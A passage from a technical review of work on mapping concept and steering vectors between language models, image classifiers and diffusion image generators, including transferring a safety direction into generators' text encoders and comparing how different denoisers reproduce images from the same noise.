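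The gap between the rotation and the best linear map may be partly due to the strength used. Murphy and Brostow chose the factor of 1.5 by testing the linear map, then used the same factor for the rotation. In another of their experiments, the two maps needed different strengths. At the lower strength, the linear map scored 85% and the rotation 72%, but with each map at its own best strength, the rotation was slightly ahead, with 87% to the linear map's 84%.

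A repeat of the test used 343 pairs from 229 further classes, with the maps refitted without those classes' names. The rotation produced the new object in 26.3% of pictures and the best linear map in 32.4%. Both rates are about half those on the first set, but the rotation still succeeded 81% as often as the linear map, compared with 83% before. The larger set probably also makes the scoring harder, because each picture could be closest to more wrong classes. Without the native vector's rate on these classes, it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from the maps.

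### How much word co-occurrence explains

GloVe is a set of word embeddings with 300 numbers each, computed from counts of how often words appear near each other. It has no layers and can't predict text. Rotating GloVe vectors into SDXL's encoders still produced the new object in 43% of pictures, 78% of the rate for lens vectors. Much of the transfer therefore needs only co-occurrence statistics, and nothing specific to a language model's activations or the Jacobian lens.

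These statistics contain a lot of structure. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, studied trees of concepts in which a bird is an animal and an animal is an organism. Words closer together in such a tree co-occur more often. They proved that, under mild conditions, the stronger directions in word vectors built from the co-occurrence table must then separate broad branches, and the weaker directions finer ones. In their example, one of the strongest directions divides plants from animals, and weaker ones divide birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found the same pattern in the stored output vectors of Gemma 2B. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) also traces patterns in simple word vectors and transformers to co-occurrence.

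The success rate fell from 55% among 40 assorted objects to 26.3% among 229. This would fit a map that identifies broad categories better than specific objects. Only a few of the 40 objects may be birds, so knowing that the target is a bird would rule out most of the alternatives, while the set of 229 contains more closely related objects. Murphy and Brostow did not test this explanation. The choice of language model made little difference, with success rates from 51 to 57% for all four.

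An explanation based on co-occurrence is compatible with the hypothesis of shared representations, since in Huh and colleagues' derivation, models converge on co-occurrence statistics. But those statistics describe events in the world, whereas GloVe uses the co-occurrence of words in text. SDXL's encoders also take in text, so the 43% can come from regularities of language without any agreement between language and vision.

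The remaining 12 points, between 43% and 55%, are harder to interpret because GloVe's vectors have 300 dimensions while the language models' have thousands, so a rotation from GloVe can reach fewer directions in the target. Murphy and Brostow controlled for this only in Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images. There, GloVe reached 51%, lens vectors limited to 300 dimensions reached 74%, and full lens vectors reached 87%. The number of dimensions alone therefore accounted for 13 of the 36 points between GloVe and the full lens vectors. If SDXL behaves similarly, fewer than 12 points of its result require a language model.

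Co-occurrence explains less of the agreement between language models. Murphy and Brostow used a chance-corrected version of CKA to compare the kernels of the lens vectors. Across model families, late layers scored 0.78, and 0.72 after the researchers removed everything that a linear fit to GloVe and a co-occurrence table could predict. The stored output vectors alone scored 0.64, so much of the agreement was already present in them before any layer was involved.

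### Image patches and classifiers that never saw text

SDXL's encoders are text models, so moving a vector into them from a language model is a transfer between text models. Two further experiments moved vectors into networks that process images.

One experiment used Qwen3-VL, in which a vision encoder cuts a picture into patches and a language model answers questions from the resulting activations. The vision encoder has no vocabulary, so Murphy and Brostow computed the derivatives of the language model's word scores at the answer with respect to the patch activations. This gave each word a lens vector in the space of patch activations. They used 1,446 words to fit rotations from four language models to this space, then added the mapped vector for "elephant" minus "dog" to the patch activations of dog photographs.

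Qwen3-VL then named the new object in 87% of tests, compared with 99% for the native vector. The effect was also limited to the part of the image where the vector was added. When the researchers put two dog photographs side by side and added the vector to one half, the model reported the new object in that half alone in 92% of cases, compared with 90% when that half held a real photograph of the new object. The researchers also asked about features such as legs or wheels without naming the object. On questions where the two objects differ, the steered model gave the new object's answer 74% of the time, compared with 6% without steering and 17 to 21% with the new object's name written into the prompt.

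Part of the effect bypasses the picture, since the same vector made the model name the new object in 26% of tests on a plain grey image. The lens vectors for the patches also come from derivatives that pass through Qwen3-VL's language model, which was trained on pictures and text together. The result therefore shows that a text-only model can supply directions that work on image activations when a language model interprets them.

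The other experiment used target models trained without language. Murphy and Brostow took 19 vision transformers trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection, with each class identified only by a number. Each class has a stored output vector, like a word in a language model, so the lens works in the same way. They matched classes to words by name, fitted a rotation on nearly 600 of them, and tested it on 120 others. The fitting set excluded close relatives of the test classes.

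| Direction of transfer | Rotation | Best linear map | Native vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model to image classifier | 3.10 | 3.68 | 13.5 |
| Image classifier to language model | 3.11 | 3.66 | 15.7 |

The figures show how much the target's score rose relative to the other classes or words, on a logarithmic scale. The transfer worked in both directions for all 437 combinations of a classifier and a language model, while rotations fitted on mismatched names had almost no effect. But the transferred effect was only 23% of the native effect in one direction and 20% in the other. Because the scale is logarithmic, this gap is very large. A rise of 3.10 multiplies the odds of the class by about 22, and a rise of 13.5 multiplies them by more than 700,000.

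Most of what carried over was the broad category rather than the specific class. About two thirds of the rise also appeared in closely related classes, so a push towards one breed of dog seemed to be mostly a push towards dogs in general. The intended class gained more than all of its relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance. Language models with 160 million parameters worked about as well as one with 32 billion, so even a small model seems to learn the shared part.

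These rates can't be compared directly with SDXL's, because one counts pictures and the other measures scores. Still, the classifiers are the only still-image models here that learned without text, and they showed the weakest transfer relative to the native vector. SDXL probably did better in large part because the component that receives the vector is a text encoder.

### When a rotation is enough

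Next-word prediction determines a model's activations only up to an invertible matrix. Balestriero and LeCun prove that activations are determined up to a rotation, but for a different kind of training. We therefore need another explanation for why a rotation maps activations between language models nearly as well as a general matrix does.

Murphy and Brostow's explanation starts from the side effects. A push of length one towards word s raises the score of word t by roughly

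vₜ · vₛ/‖vₛ‖

up to a constant. Suppose that in model A the lens vectors are (2, 0) for "dog", (1.6, 1.2) for "puppy" and (0, 2) for "carburettor". A push of length one towards "dog" raises "dog" by 2, "puppy" by 1.6 and "carburettor" by 0. If model B responds in the same way to pushes towards each of the three words, and its vectors have the same lengths, then all the inner products match, and a rotation carries one set onto the other. For instance, B's vectors might be (0, 2), (−1.2, 1.6) and (−2, 0), which is a quarter turn.

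If model C's vectors are instead (2, 0), (2.8, 1.2) and (2, 2), a push towards "dog" raises "carburettor" as much as "dog". A matrix can turn A's vectors into C's, but no rotation can, because the models respond differently. The argument runs in both directions, so a rotation is exactly as good as the match between the two models' responses. (In practice the condition concerns vectors from which the average has been subtracted, and it allows one model's to be longer by a common factor.)

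This would mean little if a model's angles were arbitrary. They would be if the next layer could undo any stretch of the activations, but Murphy and Brostow prove that normalisation prevents that. These models rescale each activation to a fixed length before a layer uses it. At length one, the activation (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). If someone doubles the first number beforehand, the activation becomes (6, 4), which rescales to (0.83, 0.55). Halving the first number again gives (0.42, 0.55), which is (0.6, 0.8) shrunk by a factor of 0.69. For the activation (5, 0), the same steps shrink the result by a factor of 0.5. Because the factor varies with the input, no single matrix in the next layer can correct it. Only rotations and uniform scaling avoid this problem.

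Normalisation makes the angles within each model meaningful, but it can't make them agree between models. Murphy and Brostow note this and conjecture that Huh and colleagues' hypothesis explains the agreement. They also trained small classifiers with a different operation in place of normalisation, and the rotation's share did not fall. This result is inconclusive because the replacement also rules out stretching.

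When two language models from different families were each steered with their own lens vectors, their side effects correlated at only 0.44 to 0.51. The correlations for mapped vectors, 0.72 and 0.78, are higher because they compare two interventions on the same target model, whose own tendencies affect both results. With ordinary activations instead of lens vectors, the two models' side effects correlated more strongly, at 0.62 to 0.68. Murphy and Brostow conclude that models converge both in their representations and in how they act on them, but the lower correlations support a much weaker version of that claim.

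A general matrix does slightly better than a rotation mainly because it can also stretch the vectors. The models' lens vectors spread out by different amounts along different axes. When Murphy and Brostow equalised the spread in each model before rotating, most of the gap closed. In SDXL, the same correction raised the rate from 55% to 60%.

The argument about responses doesn't carry over to SDXL as it stands, because the maps there lead to prompt encodings instead of lens vectors. For a rotation to work in that case, the language model's lens vectors must arrange words much as CLIP's encodings do. The 55% is evidence that they do, but it isn't evidence about whether the denoiser responds to pushes the way a language model does.

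### What a denoiser lacks

The Jacobian lens starts from an output vector for each word or class. A denoiser has no such vectors, since its output is a direction from noise to picture. Murphy and Brostow's results on vision models that also lack them are discouraging. They trained a linear layer on top of each of 14 versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learned from images without labels, to recognise the ImageNet classes. The lens vectors then shared fewer neighbours with those of language models (a score of 0.140, corrected for chance) than when the vision model's layers held random numbers (0.174). The agreement also fell as the models grew.

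The image halves of CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP 2, appeared to align with language models almost entirely because of the text halves, which supplied the output vectors. Murphy and Brostow infer that a model's lens vectors align only if its training ends in a semantic output, such as words or classes.

V-JEPA 2 complicates this because it learned without labels, by predicting hidden parts of videos, yet its lens vectors aligned with those of video models trained on labels. Steering with a rotation also worked in both directions. Its developers had added an action classifier after training, without changing the encoder. That classifier has four attention layers, while DINOv2's had a single linear layer, and V-JEPA 2 was compared only with other video models. A richer classifier may be enough to reveal structure that a linear layer misses, in which case the failure with DINOv2 is partly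 due to its simpler classifier.

A researcher could try the same on a denoiser by attaching an image classifier to its output image and computing the derivatives of the class scores with respect to the denoiser's activations. Averaging these derivatives would be a bigger problem than in a language model, because the effect of changing the activations also depends on the amount of noise. If a change at an early step moves the object and the same change at a late step alters its texture, an average over steps may describe neither effect, so the lens would probably need a separate table for each range of steps. Murphy and Brostow did not attempt this.

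The receiving model doesn't need a lens either. The SDXL maps ended in ordinary encodings, and a map could instead end in the denoiser's average activations for each word at a fixed layer and step. Results from DINOv2 and DINOv3 are mildly encouraging, since their ordinary activations matched language models better (0.215) than their lens vectors did. But the denoiser receives the encoded prompt at every step, so a successful map into its activations might only recover information from the text encoder. To separate the denoiser's own representations from the text encoder's, a researcher could add noise to real photographs and record the activations while the denoiser processes them with an empty prompt.

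Denoisers contain directions that a mapped vector could target. *SHIFT* (2026) uses pairs of prompts, such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style", to compute one steering vector for the text encoder's embedding and others for the activations inside the denoiser. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) adds fixed vectors to the image or text activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. It uses different vectors for different ranges of steps because early steps set the layout and late ones refine the detail. Both papers' vectors come from the generator itself, and Murphy and Brostow's experiments leave open whether a vector from a language model could replace them.

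## Carrying a safety direction from language models into image generators

Poppi and colleagues computed a direction from unsafe prompts to safe ones in a language model, then used only harmless texts to map it into an image generator's text encoder. With the mapped direction, the generator produced far fewer unsafe pictures, and the drop was often about as large as with a direction computed in the encoder itself. This transfer is harder to check than an object swap, where it is enough to look for the new object in the picture. A low count of unsafe pictures can mean that the safety direction transferred or that it broke the pictures, because a generator that outputs noise also produces few unsafe ones.

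### Computing the direction

The prompts came from SafeSteerDataset. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) built it in *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for pairs of prompts that describe nearly the same scene, one safe and one unsafe. The pairs cover sexual content, hate, humiliation, violence, illegal activity and disturbing images. One pair adds a swastika to a spiderweb tattoo, and another replaces the lettuce in an indoor garden with marijuana. To limit differences unrelated to safety, they kept only pairs whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.7.

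Poppi's team used 1,000 of these pairs. Let m(x) be the average of the source model's last-layer activations over the tokens of prompt x. The safety vector is the average difference between the safe prompt x⁺ and the unsafe prompt x⁻ in each pair:

v_S = (1/N) Σ [m(xᵢ⁺) − m(xᵢ⁻)]

They computed one such vector in each of three language models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3.5 9B.

### Mapping and rescaling it

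The anchors were 27,000 harmless texts from Wikipedia and from the captions of two photograph collections, COCO and Flickr. For each text, the team averaged the activations over tokens in both the source model and the target's text encoder, then subtracted each model's overall average. With the results as the columns of two matrices, H_S and H_T, they fitted three kinds of map on 80% of the anchors:

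| Map | Fitting rule |
|---|---|
| Rotation | Split H_T H_Sᵀ into UΣVᵀ by singular value decomposition (SVD) and set W = UVᵀ |
| Ridge regression | Choose W to minimise ‖W H_S − H_T‖² + λ‖W‖² |
| Small network | Train one hidden layer of 1,024 units to minimise the squared error |

Poppi and colleagues use the map only for the direction of the new vector and set its length separately. For the two linear maps, the result is

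v_T = β ‖v_S‖ · W v_S / ‖W v_S‖

Here β is the typical distance of a harmless text from the average in the target, divided by the same distance in the source. If those distances are 50 and 10, β is 5, and a source vector of length 2 becomes a target vector of length 10.

During generation, each token's activation h at the encoder's output becomes h + αv_T. The main results use α = 5, except for Z-Image-Turbo, which is more sensitive and uses α = 3. In the example, α = 5 would push every token by 50, a large shift that equals the distance between a typical text and the average.

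For a given source and target, all three maps give vectors of the same length, so any difference between their results comes from direction alone. A native vector has its own length, so it may have a stronger or weaker effect at the same α.

### What happened to the pictures

The unsafe prompts came from I2P, a benchmark of 4,703 prompts in seven categories. A picture counted as unsafe if either of two automatic detectors, NudeNet and Q16, flagged it. NudeNet detects nudity, while Q16 covers a wider range of content, including violence and gore. According to *UnsafeBench* (2024), Q16 compares CLIP's embedding of the picture with two learned vectors, one for "positive" images and one for "negative" ones, and labels the picture by whichever is closer.

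To measure side effects, Poppi and colleagues generated pictures for 5,000 harmless captions from LAION, a large collection of web images. CLIP similarity is the cosine between CLIP's embeddings of the picture and its caption, so higher is better. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the overall statistics of the generated pictures with those of a reference set, and lower is better. Each cell below gives the unsafe rate, the CLIP similarity and the FID, in that order:

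| Generator | No vector | Native | Random | From Llama, rotation | From Llama, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux.1-Schnell | 0.307 / 0.319 / 29.2 | 0.085 / 0.306 / 35.3 | 0.281 / 0.313 / 31.8 | 0.038 / 0.308 / 34.4 | 0.110 / 0.306 / 35.5 |
| Flux.1-Dev | 0.286 / 0.309 / 34.5 | 0.096 / 0.296 / 43.5 | 0.299 / 0.306 / 36.6 | 0.035 / 0.284 / 49.1 | 0.124 / 0.297 / 42.4 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.384 / 0.332 / 31.5 | 0.163 / 0.318 / 34.6 | 0.222 / 0.279 / 42.1 | 0.087 / 0.297 / 43.1 | 0.171 / 0.319 / 33.9 |
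| Z-Image-Turbo | 0.304 / 0.319 / 31.7 | 0.091 / 0.288 / 42.1 | 0.171 / 0.274 / 45.8 | 0.002 / 0.249 / 73.5 | 0.105 / 0.287 / 42.2 |

Judged only by unsafe rates, the rotation looks best. On Flux.1-Schnell it left 3.8% of pictures unsafe, compared with 8.5% for the native vector. The project page of Poppi and colleagues lists an even lower rate for this pair, 3.3%, but in the paper that figure is for the rotation from Mistral, which raised FID to 48.7.

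The team also tried a separate vector for each category of unsafe content. On Flux.1-Schnell, using the vector for the prompt's own category lowered the unsafe rate further, with about the same CLIP similarity. But this version took the category from the benchmark's labels, which a generator in ordinary use wouldn't have. For public figures and brands, such as Taylor Swift and Adidas, the team shows example pictures without the person or the logo but gives no rates.

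### Damaged pictures can pass as safe

The random vector, which was not expected to improve safety, had almost no effect on the two Flux generators. On Qwen-Image, however, it lowered the unsafe rate from 0.384 to 0.222, which is 73% of the native vector's reduction, and on Z-Image-Turbo it achieved 62% of the native vector's reduction. Images from Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo also matched harmless captions much less well than before, so the vector probably disrupted the prompt, removing much other content along with the unsafe content.

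Detectors like these can rate a broken generator as safe. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, found that NudeNet and Q16 often classify the noise from a collapsed generator as safe. Chrabąszcz and colleagues report an extreme case with Infinity, a generator that predicts an image piece by piece instead of denoising it. One of the steering methods they tested reduced its unsafe rate to zero, but the images were essentially noise, with a CLIP similarity of 0.07.

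Kil and colleagues point to a second problem, which also applies to Poppi's experiment. Researchers usually measure safety on unsafe prompts and image quality on harmless ones, so they would miss a vector that leaves a picture of a beach intact but produces only a smear for every violent prompt.

To address this, they have a vision-language model sort each picture from an unsafe prompt into one of four classes: safe, partly harmful, fully harmful or irrelevant to the request. When they tested their own safety method on harassment prompts in Stable Diffusion 3, 40.0% of the pictures were acceptable (safe or only partly harmful), 23.3% were fully harmful and 36.7% were irrelevant. A detector that only recognised fully harmful pictures would have passed 76.7% of them, including the irrelevant ones.

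The detectors also misclassify some images. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) reported 75 to 78% accuracy for one nudity detector, and on a set of clear cases, missed nudity was far more common than false alarms. These errors matter less when comparing two vectors, unless one vector produces more of the images that the detector misclassifies.

### Comparing vectors at equal prompt match

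It is fairer to compare vectors that damage the images about equally. With Llama as the source, the ridge-mapped vector's CLIP similarity is within about 0.001 of the native vector's on all four generators, and its FID is within about one point. The mapped vector achieved 85 to 96% of the native vector's reduction in unsafe pictures.

The same held on 1,000 prompts from MMA-Diffusion, a collection of attacks on image generators, where the mapped vector achieved 90 to 99% of the native reduction. (Poppi and colleagues measured only the unsafe rate there, but the vectors and strengths were the same.)

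On Qwen-Image, the ridge vector led to a lower unsafe rate than the random vector (0.171 against 0.222), and its images matched harmless captions much better (0.319 against 0.279), so random disruption can't explain these results. This is the strongest evidence in the experiment that a safety direction can move from a language model into a generator's text encoder.

The rotation is harder to judge. The rotations from Llama to Flux.1-Schnell and from Qwen3.5 to Flux.1-Dev both did better than the native vector on all three measures, so damage to harmless pictures doesn't explain their lead. But on the MMA-Diffusion prompts, the Llama rotation left 7.6% of Flux.1-Schnell's pictures unsafe, compared with 4.0% for the native vector and 6.4% for ridge. The native vector might also have done better at a higher strength.

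On Qwen-Image, the Llama rotation and the random vector had almost the same FID (43.1 and 42.1), but the rotation left far fewer unsafe pictures (0.087 against 0.222), so its direction mattered there too. However, all three rotations into Qwen-Image lowered CLIP similarity more than the native vector did, so the table doesn't show whether the rotations or the native vector would work better at the same CLIP similarity.

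Z-Image-Turbo is the least convincing case. Rotations from the three language models reduced the unsafe rate to between 0.002 and 0.005, but FID rose from 31.7 to between 59.5 and 73.5. No random vector in the experiment raised FID that much, so it is impossible to tell how much of the remaining fall in the unsafe rate, from 0.171 to 0.002, comes from the safety direction and how much from worse pictures.

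The rotation may do more damage because it keeps the parts of the vector that lie along directions in which the harmless anchors hardly vary. Ridge regression shrinks those parts, so after rescaling, its vector points mostly along directions in which ordinary prompts do vary, and the denoiser has learned to handle those. The rotated vector can push the encoded prompt into a region that contains no training captions. Poppi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

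They also steered Wan2.2, a video generator whose text encoder is UMT5-XXL, a multilingual relative of T5, on 286 unsafe prompts and checked four frames of each video. With the Llama rotation, the unsafe rate was about 0.75 at α = −3 and 0.07 at α = 5. This comparison exaggerates the benefit, because a negative α pushes towards unsafe content and the fair baseline is α = 0. But the high rate at α = −3 suggests that the vector doesn't work only by ruining the video, because that should lower the rate in both directions.

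The prompt pairs would allow a more direct test. For example, an unsafe prompt might ask for a bloodied corpse on a city pavement at night, and its safe partner for a man lying still in the same place. If steering works as intended, the image generated from the unsafe prompt should match the safe prompt well, whereas a smeared image would match neither. Running this test with the native, mapped and random vectors at several strengths would distinguish safer images from damaged ones on the unsafe prompts. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test or a replication of the experiment.

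### Mostly a transfer between language models

Although Poppi and colleagues describe their result as a transfer from language models to visual generators, they inserted the vectors only into the generators' text encoders (T5-XXL, UMT5-XXL, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3). These encoders are language models or close relatives of them, and the anchors were texts that both models could process.

Changing the text encoding is enough to change what the picture shows. In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) retrained only the text encoder, so that unsafe prompts and their paired safe prompts became hard to tell apart, and left the denoiser unchanged. They argue that a frozen denoiser can respond only to what the encoder gives it, so if no classifier of a suitable kind could distinguish the encodings of the two kinds of prompt, the denoiser would produce the unwanted content about equally often for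 both. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses T5, this method had the lowest rate of successful attacks among those they compared.

So the experiment extends the evidence on transfer between families of language models, with success measured by images instead of text. The extension isn't trivial, because T5 differs a good deal from a chat model such as Llama. Cárdenas Piepereit's attempt to match whole activations between Qwen2 and a relative of T5 did no better than chance, though mapping a single direction with 27,000 anchors is an easier task.

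The 85 to 96% is also well above the 54% that Armstrong and colleagues recovered for refusal with ordinary questions as anchors, possibly because these anchors covered the concept better. Captions mention swimsuits, crowds and knives, and Wikipedia covers wars and crimes, so even harmless texts may vary considerably along the directions that separate safe scenes from unsafe ones. Poppi and colleagues did not compute Armstrong's coverage score, which would show whether this explanation is right.

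Larger models might be better sources if they represent the world more alike. On Flux.1-Schnell, Poppi's team replaced the three source models with larger ones from the same families. The larger Qwen model made almost no difference, while Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x7B reduced unsafe pictures less and preserved the match to harmless captions better. The team suggests that larger models spread safety over more directions. A simpler possibility is that the vectors were shorter. The formula for v_T preserves the vector's length relative to the spread of harmless texts in the source, so if the safe and unsafe prompts lie relatively closer together in the larger model, the vector pushes the target less at the same α. Comparing the sources at an equal match to harmless captions would help distinguish the two explanations.

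The method's practical benefit is modest. It removes the need to run unsafe prompts through the target model, but a native vector requires only 1,000 pairs of text prompts and no images, whereas fitting the map takes 27,000 anchors. The method would be more useful if one organisation held prompts too sensitive to share and could publish the vector instead.

### Steering learned inside the generator

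Chrabąszcz and colleagues wrote the prompt pairs for a method that learns from the target model itself. For each layer they steer, they average the activations z over all tokens to get z̄, and then replace every z with

z + α · C(z̄) · (T(z̄) − z̄)

T is a small network trained to move the averages for unsafe prompts towards those for their safe partners. C is a switch that can turn the steering off when z̄ doesn't resemble the unsafe examples. In the best version for Z-Image, the switch is always on, because training also penalises T for moving the averages for safe prompts.

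They tested it on pairs left out of the training, with a safety classifier called ShieldGemma as the judge, and measured CLIP similarity on harmless COCO captions. These are their results for Z-Image without the switch:

| Steering | Unsafe pictures | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9% | 0.35 |
| Difference of averages | 10.9% | 0.34 |
| Rescaling and shifting each entry | 1.7% | 0.08 |
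| Small network, text encoder and denoiser | 7.0% | 0.33 |
| Small network, text encoder only | 2.2% | 0.32 |
| Small network, denoiser only | 35.7% | 0.34 |

The method in the third row has the lowest unsafe rate, but it is useless because its pictures no longer match their captions. The ordinary difference of averages does surprisingly well, which fits Poppi's finding that one fixed vector can remove most unsafe pictures. The two studies used different versions of Z-Image, different prompts and different judges, so their rates can't be used to rank the methods. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also trained and tested on prompts from the same collection, which probably improved their results.

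The last two rows affect what we can conclude about the denoiser from Poppi's experiment. In Z-Image, steering the text encoder alone removed nearly all the unsafe pictures, and steering the denoiser alone removed none. Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that good results require steering both parts, which their figures for Infinity support but their figures for Z-Image do not. In Infinity, steering either part alone had little effect, while steering both lowered the unsafe rate from 31.7% to 4.8%.

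Other methods do get results by intervening during denoising. Facchiano, Lenssen and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Fields*, have the denoiser predict the direction from noise to picture three times at every step: for the user's prompt, for an average of 50 prompts about clothed people, and for an average of 50 prompts about naked people. With their settings for Flux, the generator then moves along

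v_prompt + 0.3 (v_clothed − v_naked)

On 79 prompts designed to produce nudity, recomputing the direction at each step lowered NudeNet's detection rate from 70.7% to 37.3%. The best fixed vector, added at one of Flux's layers, lowered it to 41.8%. CLIP similarity on harmless captions stayed at 0.31 with the recomputed direction and fell to 0.30 with the fixed vector. Recomputing therefore had only a small advantage on this measure, though the comparison with fixed vectors covers picture quality only on harmless prompts.

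*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to Poppi's test conditions, with I2P prompts, the same two detectors and Flux.1-Dev. Xue and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders at several points in the generator, from the text encoder to the late layers of the denoiser, and steered at the point where they expected the effect to be most stable. The share of unsafe pictures fell from 24.7% to 11.5%, a 53% reduction. Poppi's ridge vector from Llama achieved a 57% reduction on the same generator, so a vector from a language model trained without images did about as well as features learned inside the generator. Xue and colleagues also reused their features for new kinds of unsafe content, but only within the generator they came from.

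## Passing unfinished images and adapters between image generators

Two denoisers can be compared without recording any activations, by giving them the same random noise and checking whether they produce the same picture. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* that separately trained models often do.

### The same noise, the same picture

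Zhang's team ran its main experiments on small diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. These models took no prompts and worked directly on the pixels of CIFAR-10's small photographs, so they had neither a text encoder nor a compressor. The team compared seven of them, with different network designs, training methods and software for taking the denoising steps. All the software was deterministic, so only the starting noise was random.

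The reproducibility score for a pair of models is the share of 10,000 noise samples for which their pictures from the same noise had SSCD embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.6. SSCD is a network that detects copied images. The least similar pair scored about 0.7. In a wider comparison of 20 models, every pair scored above 0.6, though some of the models had been trained to imitate the same teacher model.

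Most older kinds of image generator don't behave like this, and Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) explain why in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*. A generative adversarial network, for example, turns a list of random numbers into a picture, but nothing ties each number to a particular part of the picture. The network could rotate its whole noise space and still produce the same range of pictures, so two training runs end with different arrangements of that space. In a diffusion model, the noise has the same shape as the picture, and each number belongs to one place in it. Two models trained on pixels therefore share coordinates from the start and don't need a fitted map between them.

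Agreement between models also depends on the amount of training data. A large network trained on few pictures memorises them. Its best prediction is an average of the training pictures, weighted heavily towards those closest to the noisy input, so two such models turn the same noise into the same training picture. With more data, the agreement first drops and then returns once the models can produce new pictures.

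This later agreement appears even when the models are trained on different pictures. Wang's team trained a convolutional network and a transformer on each of two separate sets of 30,000 faces. From the same noise, all four models generated similar faces, which resembled each other more than they resembled the nearest training picture.

Much of this follows from simple statistics. If a model knew only the average picture and how the pixels vary together, one could calculate its output exactly. Take any of the main patterns in which the pictures vary, such as being brighter on the left than on the right. Let λ be the variance of the pictures along that pattern and σ² the variance of the starting noise. Measured along the pattern,

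picture − average = √(λ / (λ + σ²)) × (noise − average)

With σ = 10, a pattern with a variance of 100 keeps 71% of the strength it had in the noise, and one with a variance of 1 keeps 10%. If the noise is brighter on the left, the picture will be too, in any model that has learned the same average and variances.

This formula predicted much of what the trained networks generated. When Wang and colleagues split the photographs so that the two halves had different averages or variances, the networks' images matched much less closely. Generated faces that were closer to the formula's prediction also matched better across the two data sets, but the correlation was only 0.24, so the formula leaves a good deal unexplained. Two denoisers can still agree in this way without sharing any feature such as "dog" or "beach".

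### Where the agreement ends

When a generator adds fresh noise after every step, as many do, the starting noise hardly matters. Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026), in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, tested this with two models trained on different sets of faces. The average cosine similarity between the models' pictures was 0.91 when the models shared the added noise and 0.02 when they didn't. With shared added noise, the similarity was 0.93 if the starting noise was also the same and 0.89 if it was different. Noise added in the first or last fifth of the steps had less influence than noise added in between.

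The evidence for text-to-image generators is thin. Zhang and colleagues gave four releases of Stable Diffusion, 1.1 to 1.4, the same prompt about an astronaut on a horse and the same 1,000 noise samples. Even with a more lenient threshold of 0.4, only releases 1.3 and 1.4 agreed often, with a score of 0.63. The scores among 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 were below 0.21. The four releases are closely related. The developers made 1.2 by training 1.1 further, then made both 1.3 and 1.4 from 1.2, using the same training pictures for both.

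Apparently no one has published a test on independently trained text-to-image generators. Such a test would need a careful baseline, because *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports that processing several prompts together changes nearly every picture from a single model, even with the same prompt and seed (the number that fixes the noise). If the generators had different compressors, the same noise would also represent something different in each. The same seed might still produce similar layouts, since *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) found that the seed influences the location, size and depth of objects within one text-to-image model.

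Two denoisers that generate matching pictures may still respond differently to a small change in their input. Zhang's team also used their CIFAR-10 models to fill in a missing square in a photograph. At each step, the method they used corrects the picture with the derivative of the denoiser's output, which measures how the output changes when the input changes slightly. Models of similar design still agreed, but agreement between convolutional networks and transformers fell considerably. The team suggests that this is because the derivatives differ between designs, or because the half-corrected pictures are unlike anything in training. If the derivatives do differ, steering may transfer poorly between designs, since it depends on how a network responds to a change in its activations.

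### Linear maps between image latents

When two generators compress pictures differently, a researcher can fit a map between their latents. In *Comparing the latent space of generative models*, Asperti and Tonelli (2022) encode the same pictures with both models and fit a linear map by least squares. Because error in the latents is hard to interpret, they also measure error in pixels. They map a picture's latent from the first model to the second, decode it with the second model, and measure the difference from the original picture. They then compare this error with the error when the first model decodes its own latent. If the two errors are close, the map loses little of what the first model kept.

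*Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that classification and generation need different kinds of map, so a map that works for recognising pictures may not be good enough for generating them. A classifier gives the right answer as long as the mapped latent falls on the right side of a boundary, but a network that generates an image uses all the latent's numbers, including those that set brightness and fine detail.

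### Finishing another generator's picture

A latent partway through denoising is a mixture of picture and noise, and a second generator could in principle finish it. In *InstantFusion*, Dai, Bu and colleagues (2026) stopped Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) partway and gave its latent, unchanged, to another generator. SD3.5, from the same family, finished the picture smoothly. FLUX.1 kept the rough layout, with a cup in the middle of the picture, but left local artefacts.

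This is a single example, and it could work even if the two generators shared little structure. If FLUX.1 received the same prompt, it would have drawn a cup anyway, probably in the middle. Both generators also use a grid of 128 by 128 cells with 16 numbers each, in which the top left cell describes the top left of the picture. Many pictures with objects in unusual places would make a better test.

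To remove the artefacts, Dai's team gave each generator m a small encoder Eₘ, which converts its latents into a shared space, and a decoder Dₘ, which converts them back. They pass an unfinished picture x from generator A to generator B by computing D_B(E_A(x)). Adding a generator requires one more encoder and decoder, rather than a separate map to each existing generator. The team did this for SD3, FLUX.1, Qwen-Image and Z-Image.

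They trained the encoders and decoders on 50,000 pictures with captions and left the generators frozen. For each picture, every generator received the same noise at the same strength. Training minimised a weighted sum of four losses:

| Loss | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | The difference between x and Dₘ(Eₘ(x)) | 1 |
| Alignment | The distance between two generators' encodings of the same noisy picture | 1 |
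| Dynamics | The difference between two generators' denoising steps in the shared space | 0.1 |
| Length | The difference in length between two generators' encodings | 0.0001 |

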